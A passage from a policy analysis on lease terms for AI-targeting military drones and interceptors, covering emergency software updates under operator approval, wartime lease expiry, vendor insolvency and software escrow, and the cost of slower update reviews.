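The American memorandum on counter-drone weapons offers a partial model. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and may give interim or time-limited approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. Lawyers should generally finish their review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Hegseth has since issued a "corrected copy" of recent counter-drone guidance, apparently the same memorandum (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently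 unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so a client that borrows the wording should use the later text.

For the leased drones, the client's testers could run the fix on stored footage in a few hours, with a lawyer present. The commander could then accept it for seven days in one sector, provided that an operator approves every strike from clear live video. After seven days the drones would return to the previous version unless the full procedure had finished. They should not shut down, because the client would lose the weapon during the battle.

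Farmers also cover their lorries with canvas, so a fix that helps the drones find hidden launchers may well cause them to mistake a farmer's lorry for one. If the drones attack without an operator's approval, the short procedure is inadequate, and the commander should use them only for surveillance until the longer tests are complete. A gun that protects a base from incoming missiles is a better candidate for a quick fix, because far fewer civilian objects fly towards it at the speed of a missile.

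The commander, not the vendor, should declare the emergency that allows a software update to go through a shorter process, because the vendor might otherwise use that process for every release. Commanders can abuse it too, since nearly every fix looks urgent in a war, so the lease could limit each emergency version to one renewal.

### A lease that expires in wartime

The published proposals contain little about leases that end during a war, so the terms here are inferences. Suppose a client goes to war in March and is still fighting when its lease ends in June. The vendor may want its drones back, or its technicians may refuse to travel to a country under attack.

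The lease should let the client keep the drones at the same rent until some months after the fighting ends, or buy them at a price fixed at signing. It should also prohibit any software expiry date that could ground the drones, because the client could otherwise have the right to keep them but be unable to fly them.

The vendor's government can still overrule these terms. It may refuse to license the longer stay, and no contract can oblige a company to break its home state's law. Before signing, the client should ask for a licence that covers both the extension and the purchase, although some governments will not promise that much in advance.

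A vendor could also fairly object that, if it learns during the war that the client is using the drones against civilians, an automatic extension would force it to keep supporting those attacks. As a compromise, the extension could cover the drones and the software already on them, but not new versions or visiting technicians. The vendor could then stop helping without switching anything off. The terms could also depend on the weapon. A client can reasonably refuse any suspension of interceptors that protect its cities, while a lease for attack drones could let the vendor end it with, say, 60 days' notice if a UN inquiry finds serious violations.

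Without updates, the drones would become less useful as the season changed or the enemy brought in new vehicles, so the testers should repeat their tests on recent footage every month.

### A vendor that goes bankrupt or withdraws

If a vendor becomes insolvent, its creditors may claim the leased drones, so the lease should give the client an option to buy them. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce terms triggered by insolvency, so it is safer to tie the option to another event, such as two missed maintenance visits.

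The client also needs the software. Companies that depend on a supplier's program often have the supplier deposit a copy with a neutral third party, an arrangement called escrow. For a targeting system, source code alone would be nearly useless. The client would also need the trained model, the training images, the tools that build the software, and the digital keys the drones require before they accept a new version. The deposit should be held in the client's country from the start, under an export licence, because the home state might refuse to release it later. Once a year, the client's engineers should build the software from the deposit and check that it gives the same scores as the version on the drones.

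American bankruptcy law lets a customer keep using licensed software when the failed company's trustee abandons the licence, but it doesn't make the trustee provide updates. A state leasing the weapon would have to hire its own engineers, perhaps from the vendor's unpaid staff.

A vendor that withdraws by choice is a different problem, because it still exists and may oppose the release of the deposit. Wei and Shu propose a useful test for buyers, which is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. They want designers to plan for a reduced mode of operation. The leased drones, for example, could fly as cameras while soldiers look for launchers by eye. A replacement model would come after the full procedure. Civilian contracts often require the supplier to help with the change, and *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* lists termination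 and transition support among its priority terms. Such a promise helps if the company leaves on good terms, but not if it goes bankrupt and nobody is left to keep the promise.

### The cost of slower updates

According to Goussac and Boulanin, an advantage from new AI in Ukraine can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures. If an advantage lasts three months, a three-week procedure uses up nearly a quarter of it. Ukraine has chosen speed by letting its military units buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, and its digital ministry has no plans to regulate AI in the defence sector. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

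Using the invented figures, suppose 100 launchers and 4,900 civilian objects pass along the road while the client checks the update. The old version misses 20 launchers. The new one would miss ten at the higher threshold, so the delay lets ten more escape, and some of them may fire on a town. If the client had installed the update on the first day without changing the threshold, the drones would have missed five launchers but raised more than 70 additional false alerts.

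If the drones attack without approval, those figures make immediate installation indefensible, but if a rested operator checks every alert against clear video, installing them sooner might save lives. A client can also shorten the delay without skipping any step, for example by keeping its test footage ready and starting the background trial before the lawyers finish.

Extra terms also cost money and may drive vendors away. According to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), American defence contracts for commercial products already carry nearly sixty mandatory clauses, and the time the Pentagon takes to award a contract affects whether AI companies compete for it. A small state has much less business to offer than the Pentagon. Goussac and Boulanin think published requirements could reduce the cost, because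 suppliers could design for them from the start instead of altering a finished product.

Small clients of the same vendor could also bargain together and share a testing centre. Britain's defence ministry began trying out the AI Model Arena, a common platform that compares models on performance, reliability and security, in November 2025. Each client would still need footage from its own roads.

A state that can win only a few terms should start with the right to refuse and reverse updates, and custody of the logs and old software versions. Its own staff could then find out what a bad update had done and undo it, even if the vendor refused to help.
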